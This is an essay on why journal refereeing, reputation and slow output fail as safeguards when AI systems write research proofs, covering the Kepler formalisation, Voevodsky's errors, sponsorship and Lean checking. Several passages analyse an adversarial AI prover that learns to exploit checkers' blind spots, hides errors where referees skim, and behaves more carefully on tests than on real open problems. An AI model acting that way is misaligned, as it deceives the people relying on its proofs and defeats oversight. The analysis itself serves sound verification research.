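# Where human proof-checking institutions fail as models for verifying AI provers

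## How people check proofs and what their methods assume

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement, the theorem, follows from assumptions mathematicians already accept. Anyone with the right training can in principle check a proof by following its steps, but many people who rely on a theorem have never read its proof. They trust the theorem because a journal had an expert, called a referee, read the paper before accepting it, and because other mathematicians have since used the result without problems. These habits developed when humans wrote the proofs. AI systems now also write proofs of research-level statements, and anyone who receives one has to decide how far these reasons for trust still apply.

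### Provers, checkers and formal proofs

The prover is the person or AI system that produces a proof and claims it is correct. The checker is the person, AI model or program that decides whether to accept it. A false acceptance occurs when a checker accepts a wrong proof, and the checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs it accepts.

That rate describes only the checker. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are wrong. Suppose a referee passes every correct paper and one wrong paper in five. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, the referee accepts 920 papers, of which 20, or about 2 percent, are wrong. If 500 are wrong, the referee accepts 600, of which 100, or about 17 percent, are wrong, though the referee is just as careful. So a journal may have a good record largely because its authors submit few wrong papers.

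Most published proofs are prose with formulas, and their authors leave out steps that an expert can supply. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language that a program can check. The language and its checking software together make up a proof assistant, and much of the recent work with AI uses one called Lean. Klowden and Tao (2026) estimate in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that converting an ordinary proof into a formal one by hand takes five to ten times as long as writing the original.

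The kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant, makes the final check of each step. Bugs in other parts of the system do little harm, because those parts only propose steps that the kernel then accepts or rejects. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is a few hundred lines of code, and that its logic has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms.

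### From the author's desk to the textbook

Few people have studied how mathematicians check each other's work. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), the largest study, draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people working for publishers, and on about 100 technical referee reports. All the interviewees held the author mainly responsible for correctness. One editor complained of junior colleagues who would not build on their own theorem until a journal had accepted it. Authors check the steps that worry them, and the errors that remain tend to be in steps they found obvious.

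Colleagues check the proof next, in conversation, in seminars and by reading preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them). They test whether the main idea makes sense and mostly don't check the details. Andrew Wiles gave a lecture course on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Nick Katz in the audience, and neither noticed that one step failed. Katz found the flaw later, as a referee, when he emailed Wiles a series of questions and Wiles could not answer one of them.

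At the most prestigious journals, an editor first asks several senior people for a quick opinion on whether the result matters. Nobody has checked the proof at this point, though someone may warn the editor that the author has had "correctness issues" before. If the opinions are favorable, the editor looks for a technical referee, often a younger mathematician with the patience to read closely. Editors usually use only one because they think it wasteful to have two people repeat so much work. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said this review takes eight to ten hours on average, though some papers take 50 hours or several weeks.

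Referees rarely read line by line. They look for the structure of the argument, then for the place where the difficulty must be. One told Greiffenhagen that he opens a 70-page paper at page 37 if he knows the crucial step must be there. Referees slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods behind it, or when the writing suddenly becomes careless. They read plausible passages less closely. Another referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent and simply believed the second part. Referees also check the work of a known author in a familiar area less closely than that of a recent PhD.

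The problems referees find are usually gaps, where they cannot see how one line leads to the next, and seldom outright mistakes. Authors can fill most gaps. Occasionally, nobody can settle whether the proof is correct. One interviewee and a colleague spent weeks on a paper they did not believe without finding an error.

Greiffenhagen summarises smaller studies with similar findings. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees typically skip some details, consider the author's reputation and compare results with what they already know. Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, only half of whom expected a referee to check every detail. Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians and found no common practice. These studies rely on how people say they read, so they don't measure how many errors referees catch. Greiffenhagen's sample also leans towards strong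 journals. Journals in the top two of four ranks came up 78 times in his interviews, and those in the bottom two came up 27 times. Several of the editors he interviewed suspected that weaker journals did hardly any refereeing.

Publication, then, probably means that one competent person was fairly satisfied with the proof. Mathematicians find further errors when they try to apply a theorem or prove it another way, and often it is the original author who finds them. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses can remain indefinitely. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes another stage after publication, which he calls the slowest, in which the field reworks a result into the form that textbooks teach. Some prize rules allow time for errors to emerge after publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, waits two years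 after a solution is published in a refereed journal before considering an award.

### How many errors get through

Published corrections are a poor measure of how many errors there are. Klowden and Tao note that some mistakes lead to formal errata, while others go uncorrected or are known only as folklore among specialists. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012), a complaint by a mathematician who had trouble getting corrections published, describes editors who plead lack of space but continue to favor new material. If that is common, a field may have few published corrections because its editors are reluctant to print them.

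A better estimate comes from 84 reviews of published papers that George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist and unusually careful reader, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) judged that 28 of the reviews reported an error, which he defines as an incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author believed to be true. So a third of the papers had an error, and in 11 of them, about one in eight of the total, the result itself was false. The sample covers only one reviewer's area of ring theory, and Lamport had to guess what each author believed to separate errors from typing slips. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, some 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times, although he settled one borderline case so that the totals would agree. Two theorems in those 51 papers were false because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had already found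 errors. Two more of the 51 papers only corrected mistakes that his earlier reviews had pointed out, so at least some authors responded.

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) provides a much larger but much weaker count. Rivin developed an automated reviewing system with help from GPT-5 and Claude and ran it on papers from a preprint server. The system flagged errors in 11.4 percent of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems and 3.6 percent of 446 on geometric topology. These percentages are best read as rates of flagging, because Rivin does not report how many of the flags hold up when a person checks them. He also gives the total as over 37,000 papers in the abstract but over 65,000 in the conclusion. On four of seven papers by Euler that it flagged, the system returned the verdict "both wrong", meaning that the model's own attempt had also failed.

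Neither count gives a false acceptance rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many wrong papers referees rejected, and journals do not publish that number. Lamport's figures do suggest that mathematics functions despite many faulty proofs in print, most of them of true theorems.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, it consisted of 250 pages of ordinary argument and more than 3 gigabytes of computer code and data. Plus was reporting from a Royal Society meeting where Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, described what followed. The *Annals*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, had invited the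 paper and hoped to verify it completely. Referees had reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang, a Berkeley professor, had claimed a proof around 1990 and Hales had published counterexamples to it.

Twelve referees began checking Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1999. Much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest, according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The panel gave up after four years. Its head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99 percent certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees "became exhausted and quit", and that the full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission.

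The 99 percent figure was a judgement by someone who had seen many samples. MacPherson said that wherever the referees looked, they found things as Hales had described them, but there was too much to look at. Judging the unread parts by the parts they read is reasonable if any remaining mistakes are honest errors, made by a prover who is not selecting output to get past the checker. Such errors are not especially likely to be in the parts nobody read.

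Hales had meanwhile decided to bypass the referees, and in January 2003 he announced a project to produce a formal proof. A large international group finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work years and about half a million lines of proof script. Checking the main part takes about five hours on a laptop, and checking the nearly one thousand inequalities that the argument depends on takes about 5,000 more processor hours. At least three parties, including an anonymous referee, ran the whole check, and Mark Adams confirmed the main part in a second proof assistant.

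The formalisation supports the referees' confidence in the theorem, but it also exposed errors in the proof they read. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors and repaired a significant one in the published proof of one central estimate. They do not claim to have certified the 1998 proof, since they formalised a rewritten version that divides up space in a different way.

A formal proof also leaves something for a person to read. What the software established is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number N of ball centres inside a sphere of radius r satisfies

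N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

Comparing volumes shows that this inequality is Kepler's claim. Ignoring balls that stick out at the edge, N balls of volume 4π/3 fill a share N/r³ of a container of volume 4πr³/3. Dividing the inequality by r³ bounds that share by π/√18 + c/r, which approaches π/√18, about 0.74, as the container grows. If the group had mistyped the inequality, the kernel would still have checked the proof, but of the wrong theorem. This would be a statement mismatch, a gap between what a formal proof establishes and the theorem or written argument it is supposed to support. The group also proved the theorem in HOL Light by assuming two large results, which it established in separate runs, one of them in another proof assistant, so someone had to check that the results matched the assumptions.

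The *Annals of Mathematics* changed its rule after refereeing the Kepler proof. It had relied on teams of referees to check the computer sections thoroughly. Under the current statement on its *Editorial Board* page, the journal considers computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part in the traditional manner. They may skip a line-by-line reading of the computer part and instead examine how the authors guarded against error. The editors' examples are interval arithmetic, which carries upper and lower bounds through a calculation so that rounding cannot lead to a false conclusion; code that an interested person can easily follow; and redundant calculations. Authors must also supply the code, its documentation and its output for the journal's website.

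The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) put more weight on outsiders, who should be able to examine all relevant calculations. Under the *Annals* rule, a referee mainly judges the authors' precautions. This is a sensible way to save the referee work when the authors want to find their own bugs.

### Five supports and what they assume

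Behind the path of a proof, and behind expert certification in other professions, stand five supports.

| Support | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and reputation | Gives authors a reason to check their own work and tells referees where to look harder | The prover has one lasting name and loses something when a proof fails |
| Slow output | Keeps submissions near the number that experts can read | Writing a plausible proof takes about as much effort as checking it, or more |
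| Independent checkers | Lets one reader catch what another missed | Readers make different mistakes |
| Time to agree | Lets errors surface as people use the result | Users can wait, and somebody does use it |
| Legal liability | Makes someone pay for a false assurance | A court can find a person or firm with a duty and the means to pay |

An auditor who signs off false accounts, or an engineer who certifies an unsafe structure, can be sued or lose their licence. Liability hardly matters in pure mathematics, where a mathematician who publishes a false theorem loses some standing and may or may not publish a correction.

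The other four assumptions depend on each other. Editors use reputation to ration scarce referees, and one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said the process would break down if every paper got the scrutiny that a new PhD's paper gets. Most papers have one referee, so independent checking comes largely from later readers, who need time to do it. The other three assumptions all rely on papers being produced slowly, and the strain on that one began before AI, when editors already said there were too many papers and not enough referees.

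AI researchers borrow from human institutions because both must deal with a checker who knows less than the prover and cannot redo the work. A journal referee, for example, may have ten hours to judge an argument that may have taken years. In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, much as lawyers do in court, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model writes solutions and a weaker one learns to tell right from wrong, as an author writes for a sceptical referee. Both methods aim for soundness, a guarantee that the checking procedure rarely or never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Human refereeing never had such a guarantee, and has worked tolerably with authors who were mostly trying to be right.

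### What changes when the prover is an AI system

AI provers are already good enough to make checking their proofs a practical problem. Tao describes a test in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose solutions had not been posted online, and expert referees graded the answers. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was flawless or needed only minor revision, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. No system did so for the other three. Someone with one answer from one system cannot tell from these totals whether it meets that standard.

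An AI prover, unlike a human author, can be copied. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recounts OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 of a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. By his account, about ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours, as 166 pages of text with 616,000 lines of Lean, and when he wrote, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the full text. Agreement among ten thousand mathematicians would be overwhelming evidence for a proof, but agreement among ten thousand copies of one model may amount to little more than one opinion, because the copies are prone to correlated errors, meaning that they miss the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Two referees who each miss one wrong proof in ten will both miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent,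 but close to one in ten if the second is in effect a copy of the first. Copying also weakens reputation, since a company can retire a model under one name and release a similar one under another.

Safeguards that take time work less well when proofs are produced quickly. The Kepler panel spent four years checking a single proof and did not finish, while the Navier–Stokes agents took less than four days. Journals developed when proofs were scarce, and Tao expects them to cope badly when proofs are abundant.

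The third difference is that an AI prover may be adversarial, meaning that its output is selected, by intent or by training, to be accepted whether or not it is correct. Human authors seldom behave this way, and none of Greiffenhagen's interviewees suggested that authors leave gaps on purpose. An AI prover can do so without any bad intent, because if developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, training strengthens whatever gets accepted, including tricks that exploit the checker's weak spots. The informal signs that referees use are especially vulnerable. Klowden and Tao describe the "smell" by which experienced mathematicians judge an argument before checking its steps, and they warn that AI-written mathematics can look flawless while containing mistakes as basic as calling all odd numbers prime.

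A referee who reads some pages of a proof closely and trusts the rest assumes that the prover hasn't learned which pages referees skip. A proof assistant's kernel checks every step, which leaves a prover much less room to hide errors in individual steps. A human still has to read the statement being proved and check for deliberate tampering. Hales and colleagues called it extremely unlikely that HOL Light would produce a false theorem, but they excluded cases where a user hacks the system on purpose.

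## Finding someone who answers for the proof

An author's reputation deters carelessness and helps readers judge how likely a new proof is to be right. For human authors, both effects depend on publishing under the same name over time. An AI system can have a long, well-measured record and still have nothing to lose if a proof is wrong, so the two effects need separate replacements.

### What trust in an author costs

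Vladimir Voevodsky was about as trusted as a mathematician can be. The Institute for Advanced Study (2014), where he was a professor, credits his work with leading to the solutions of two well-known conjectures, Milnor's and Bloch–Kato. In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) described two of his own errors that had lasted for years.

The first mistake was in a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the basis for a new theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne, another professor at the Institute, took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be repaired, but Voevodsky proved a weaker one that was enough for all the applications. The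 corrected argument appeared in 2006.

The second error was in a 1989 paper Voevodsky wrote with Michael Kapranov. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted what he said was a counterexample to its main result, but he could not point to the step that failed. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the two authors, which Voevodsky attributed partly to their strong reputations. Voevodsky still believed the result until the autumn of 2013.

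Voevodsky thought the first error had survived because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, looks like arguments they already accept and comes from an author they trust. Their trust in him was probably justified for his papers in general, but it couldn't show whether that particular lemma was correct, and it discouraged the close reading that would have exposed the mistake. Fear of embarrassment didn't help either, because Voevodsky believed the lemma. Such fear prevents only errors that an author suspects or could find with more effort.

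### When the risk of exposure deters

Let G be what a prover gains when a checker accepts a wrong proof, L what the prover loses if someone later exposes the error, and p the chance of exposure. Submitting a proof known to be wrong brings G − pL on average, so a prover that weighs gains against losses will hold back when

pL > G.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the condition. Suppose a mathematician gains 1 unit from an accepted paper and would lose 10 if exposed, and readers eventually expose three wrong papers in ten. Then pL is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is well above G. Deterrence would fail if readers exposed fewer than one in ten. Voevodsky's account suggests that fame both strengthens and weakens deterrence, since a famous author has more to lose but also has readers who check less.

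The condition applies to carelessness as well as fraud. Suppose another month of checking has a one in ten chance of finding an error that the mathematician cannot fix. Finding it avoids an expected loss of 3 units but forfeits a paper worth 1, so the month is worth 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 units on average. If pL were less than G, the month's value would be negative, and a purely self-interested author would prefer not to check.

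An AI model has no career to damage. If someone exposes an error, the developer can correct the model, replace it or do nothing, but in each case the model loses nothing comparable to a mathematician's standing. L is therefore close to 0, and so is pL. Better detection can't make up for this, because even if readers exposed every wrong proof (p = 1), L would still have to be larger than G. Developers can penalise errors during training, but only those their checker catches at the time.

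The laboratory behind the model does have a reputation to lose, but it may publish so many proofs that no single failure matters much. Suppose it would lose 1,000 units of standing if all its proofs were worthless, and a proportionate amount if only some were. If it publishes 500 proofs, it loses 2 units for each failure, so pL is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1. If it publishes 50, it loses 20 units for each failure, and pL is 6. Losses may not be proportionate, and one wrong proof of a famous conjecture could embarrass a laboratory far more than a dozen obscure mistakes. But 0.3 is probably too high a chance of exposure for an obscure proof in a batch of 500, because few people will read it.

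### Names that are cheap to change

Reputation also deters less if a prover with a bad record can start again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem on the early internet, where someone thrown out of one support group could join another as a stranger. In its model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up each name's history. Cooperation can last if names are permanent, because players punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. But a cheat who can freely take a new name returns as a newcomer and escapes punishment.

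Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which in the model means that established players often cheat them in their first round. That makes an old name with a good record worth more than a new one. This hurts honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable pattern of play does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. The players lose a share α/(2 − α) of the payoff from full cooperation, where α is the fraction who leave and are replaced by newcomers each round. The loss is about 5 percent if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 14 percent if a quarter do.

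A new version of an AI model is a newcomer of this kind. A cautious checker will distrust it until it has built up a record, even if it is better than the old one, and this caution does more harm the more often developers release new versions. The comparison is loose because developers mostly release new versions to improve their models, not to escape a bad reputation, but a reader can't easily tell which motive led to a release.

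Friedman and Resnick also considered charging a fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich players keeps out poor ones. In mathematics, a fee large enough for OpenAI to notice would have kept out hobbyists and undergraduates. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that, until May 2026, these two groups had used public models to produce most of the new AI solutions to problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Friedman and Resnick's other remedy was an identifier that a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person. The nearest equivalent for AI provers is to count every version's errors against its developer, whose name is harder to change.

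The people who use the models could still answer for the proofs. But thousands of them can submit proofs from the same model under their own names, and when one proof fails, the failure doesn't affect the other submitters' records. Some also hide the model's role. In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), an online thread about AI-written proofs, Jason Rute recalled a doctoral student who had got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and did not want to admit it. Timothy Chow warned in the same thread that if admitting to AI use means months of extra work with a proof assistant, most people will lie.

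### A track record for each version

Copying makes deterrence harder, but it makes a prover's reliability much easier to measure. A tester can keep one version of an AI model fixed, run it on a thousand problems with known answers, and count the mistakes. Nobody can set a mathematician that many research problems. Suppose the model offers 1,000 proofs and 30 are wrong, an error rate of 3 percent. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 4 percent. A mathematician with one known error in 30 papers has nearly the same observed rate, but the interval runs from about 0.1 to 17 percent.

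Someone has to determine which of the thousand proofs are wrong, including any that reach the right answer by a faulty argument. Including some false statements helps, because any proof of those must be wrong. The average error rate can also be much lower than the rate in a particular field. If all 30 errors are in the 100 topology problems, the system is wrong 30 percent of the time in topology and hardly ever elsewhere.

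Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, helped build a test that treats every AI system alike. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gave five systems the same 68 Erdős problems, all unsolved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or about two problems. This success rate can't be used to estimate how often the system's prose proofs are wrong. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that OpenAI does not share all the cases in which its internal model failed on an open problem or produced a wrong solution, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the successes they see.

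Even a good record applies only to the version tested, since an update can remove some errors and introduce others. The record also depends on how people use the model. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two of the hobbyists in the Quanta Magazine article, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem seem easier than it was. Price would then give the solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until he had something that looked workable. An error rate measured on first answers is a poor guide to the results of such a process. The repeated checks may remove mistakes, or they may leave only those that every copy misses.

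A system's track record can be misleading on harder problems even if it gives no more wrong proofs per problem. Suppose it solves 970 of 1,000 test problems and offers wrong proofs for the other 30. On 1,000 open problems, it might solve only 30, give up on 940 and again offer 30 wrong proofs. Half the proofs it offers would then be wrong, compared with 3 percent on the test problems.

The record is least useful if the prover behaves differently when the stakes are high. An adversarial prover might be careful on anything that looks like a test and less careful where nobody knows the answer. Barreto and Price's experience shows that telling a model a problem is open can change how much progress it makes, though they did not report a change in its honesty. Testers can make test problems harder to tell from real ones by writing new problems, keeping the solutions private and mixing them with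 real ones.

### People who sign for AI proofs

A track record helps readers judge how likely a proof is to be correct, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable if the proof is wrong. That requires a sponsor, a named person or organisation that answers for a proof an AI system produced. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is the main statement of this principle in mathematics. A working group wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Under the declaration, responsibility for the correctness of a published result remains "exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used. Authors should disclose those tools, and nobody should give credit or responsibility to an automated system.

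The rule restores the person with something to lose that the deterrence condition requires, but how much that person has to lose varies. A professor risks a career, while a hobbyist with another job may risk only some embarrassment. The rule also can't ensure that sponsors are able to check what they sign. Price admits that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from chatbots. With Barreto's help, he has found mathematicians willing to check them, and he and Barreto are co-authors, with Tao and others, of a paper solving one of Erdős's more significant problems.

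Many other proofs have no such backing. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people are posting 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system has written and checked and no human has read. Tao says Erdős problem sites already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. No expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of these, and in several cases the submitters have said they aren't qualified to. The people who put their names on these proofs are nominally responsible for them, but their names give readers little assurance if they can't judge the argument.

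Tao's own rule of thumb addresses this more directly. He thinks a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to others. Someone who has only prompted a chatbot would probably fail once the audience asked questions. Preparing such a talk also takes time, which limits how many AI proofs one person can sponsor.

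A talk tests the sponsor better than it tests the proof, though. An audience that follows the main ideas can confirm that the speaker understands them and still miss a wrong lemma. Katz missed the flaw in Wiles's proof when he heard it in lectures. Voevodsky's lectures did expose his mistake, but Deligne was checking every step.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. A companion paper contained a streamlined version of the proof and comments by nine leading mathematicians on its correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. The nine were unusually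 well placed to vouch for the proof because they understood the argument and had reputations of their own to lose. Few proofs will attract that much expert attention, and a laboratory that publishes hundreds at once cannot expect it for each of them.

### Putting a laboratory's standing at risk

Some critics want the laboratories to face an audience. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argued, with Alan Perlis, that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process in which people read, criticise and reuse its proof. In November 2026, after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton challenged laboratories in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) to choose one important result and submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where a representative would explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions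 from the floor. Repeated wrong or incoherent results would damage the company's name, and they argue that OpenAI avoided this risk by posting the manuscripts online.

Presenting one result at a time would help deterrence, because a failure could not disappear among hundreds of other papers, and questions from specialists would make exposure more likely. But a place on the program is very little evidence that a result is true, since the society accepts all reasonable abstracts and mainly screens out unintelligible papers and hopeless ones, such as elementary proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. DeMillo and Lipton regard this openness as a strength because it keeps the chance to speak separate from a judgement that the result is true, but it also makes the deterrent depend entirely on what the audience notices and remembers.

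Their argument is weakest where they claim, without evidence, that the penalty falls as heavily on companies as on individual academics. They say errors led OpenAI to withdraw and revise several manuscripts soon after releasing them, but they don't identify anything the company lost as a result. A company earns its money from customers and investors, who may remember the announcement and never hear about the correction. The Leiden Declaration criticises this incentive, noting that press releases and blog posts publicise results "on market timelines", before mathematicians have evaluated them.

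Laboratories have some reason to care what mathematicians think, because they want to hire them. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine who commented on the Erdős result, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving academia for OpenAI, on the same day he received the Fields Medal. A laboratory known for careless proofs might find it harder to recruit people like him. Companies therefore probably have something to lose, but less than an academic whose whole career depends on what other mathematicians think.

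DeMillo and Lipton also object that expert referees are reportedly screening some of the manuscripts in advance. They say it violates the norms of peer review to use hand-picked reviewers who know where a paper came from and what verdict to expect. This would disqualify them as independent referees, but it matters less for sponsors, who openly support the proof, as long as readers don't count their support as a separate check.

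### How much a formal proof leaves to trust

Supporters of formal proof can answer that none of this should be necessary. Tao describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer depends on the reputation or diligence of its author. Chow argued similarly in the Lean thread that the origin of a properly vetted argument shouldn't matter. This is a strong reply for the individual steps, because the kernel applies the same rules to a proof by Voevodsky as to one by an unknown model.

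The reply covers only proofs that someone has formalised. By DeMillo and Lipton's count, Lean had checked 162 of the 722 manuscripts, so the other 560 still need a reader or a trustworthy author. They also argue that even the 162 depend on trust, because the definitions behind a formal statement can cause a statement mismatch. Their example is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. The formula is true of the convex solids Euler had in mind, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on a definition that excluded such cases. An AI prover that chooses its own definitions could make the theorem true by leaving out the difficult cases.

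The checking software can also be wrong. DeMillo and Lipton cite invalid AI-generated proofs that Lean accepted in 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Their conclusion that formal verification has only hidden the need for trust goes too far, because experts can examine one kernel on behalf of everyone who uses it, and reading a theorem's statement and definitions usually takes far less work than reading its whole proof.

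Somebody competent still has to do that reading. Eric Vergo, a former engineer, spent about 100 hours prompting Claude Code, an AI coding tool, which produced more than 3,000 lines of Lean about a known relationship between certain polynomials and roots of unity. Lean accepted the proof, but Vergo told the Lean Zulip thread that he was not qualified to judge whether it was legitimate, because it used objects and techniques he did not understand. Chow replied that if the code compiles, the only possible mathematical errors are a major bug in Lean or a theorem that is not what it seems. Vergo had no reason to suspect a bug and didn't think the statement was wrong, but he couldn't be sure.

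Kim Morrison suggested in the thread that an AI-generated project shouldn't count unless it makes this reading easy. One file would contain only the statement of the main theorem, using nothing beyond the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library. A second would prove exactly that statement and could draw on anything else in the project. A reviewer could then concentrate on the first file and let Lean check the proof. If Mathlib lacked a definition that the theorem needed, Morrison would want a human to contribute it before looking at the AI-generated proof.

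FrontierMath Erdős already divides the work in a similar way. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, says that software wrote Lean statements for 17 problems that had none, and that Bloom reviewed each one to confirm that it matched the original problem. Bloom vouches for the translation, and Lean checks any proof a system submits.

A prose proof from an AI system needs a much more capable sponsor, and there is a case for holding it to a higher standard than a human proof. Emily Riehl, whose proposal to require formal verification of AI-generated proofs started the Lean thread, argued that a human proof is backed by more evidence than the written text. Its authors can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. A sponsor who has only read an AI system's output may not be able to supply what is missing.

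Tao would go further and treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. That makes sense for a journal, whose readers want to learn from the argument. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can reasonably accept a formal proof from a prover with no reputation, if the checking software is sound and a competent person has vouched for the statement.

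## Choosing which proofs to check when output is cheap

Someone who vouches for a proof still has to read it, and experts don't have more time to read when proofs become easier to write. The effort of writing a paper used to limit submissions and discourage people from writing up arguments they doubted. An AI prover can produce a manuscript in hours, so the people who check proofs now have to decide which ones deserve their time.

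### What the effort of writing kept out

The effort of writing out a proof discourages authors from submitting doubtful arguments. Suppose a published theorem is worth 240 working days to its author, and writing out the proof takes 60. The work is worthwhile on average only if the argument has at least a 60/240, or 25 percent, chance of being right. If an AI system cuts the author's share of the work to one day, the threshold drops to 1/240, or about 0.4 percent. An equally honest author would then find many more doubtful arguments worth submitting.

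The filter has never kept out every bad proof. Tao points out that any mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Experts can usually dismiss these quickly based on the writing, but polished AI-written proofs are harder to dismiss.

The effort of writing a proof also showed that the author believed the result. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, who feels less motivated to read a paper by a language model because a human author believes the claims are true, while the model only makes them plausible.

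Tao describes a subtler problem, which is that AI-written proofs can give a referee with limited time fewer clues about which steps to check closely. Where a human author struggled, the text often contains an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and an experienced reader slows down there. In AI-written proofs, hard and routine steps can look equally easy, or trivial steps can get long explanations while the new idea gets a short one.

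### Where the queue forms

Tao divides the life of a solved problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, an author explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually the field works it into its standard theory.

Tao expects abundant proofs to create a backlog at every stage. Proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Even correct, well-written papers will overwhelm volunteer referees, and more will be published than a field can absorb. Speeding up one stage therefore moves the backlog to the next. Proof assistants can help with verification, and Tao thinks AI systems will get better at exposition, but authors and their software can't make other mathematicians accept a result.

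Tao deliberately assumes that AI systems will become capable enough for this to happen, and he doesn't estimate how long the queues will be. Seven weeks after the date on his essay, OpenAI provided a test case.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, in a public repository. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts claimed progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI calls each of the 372 a result family, which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

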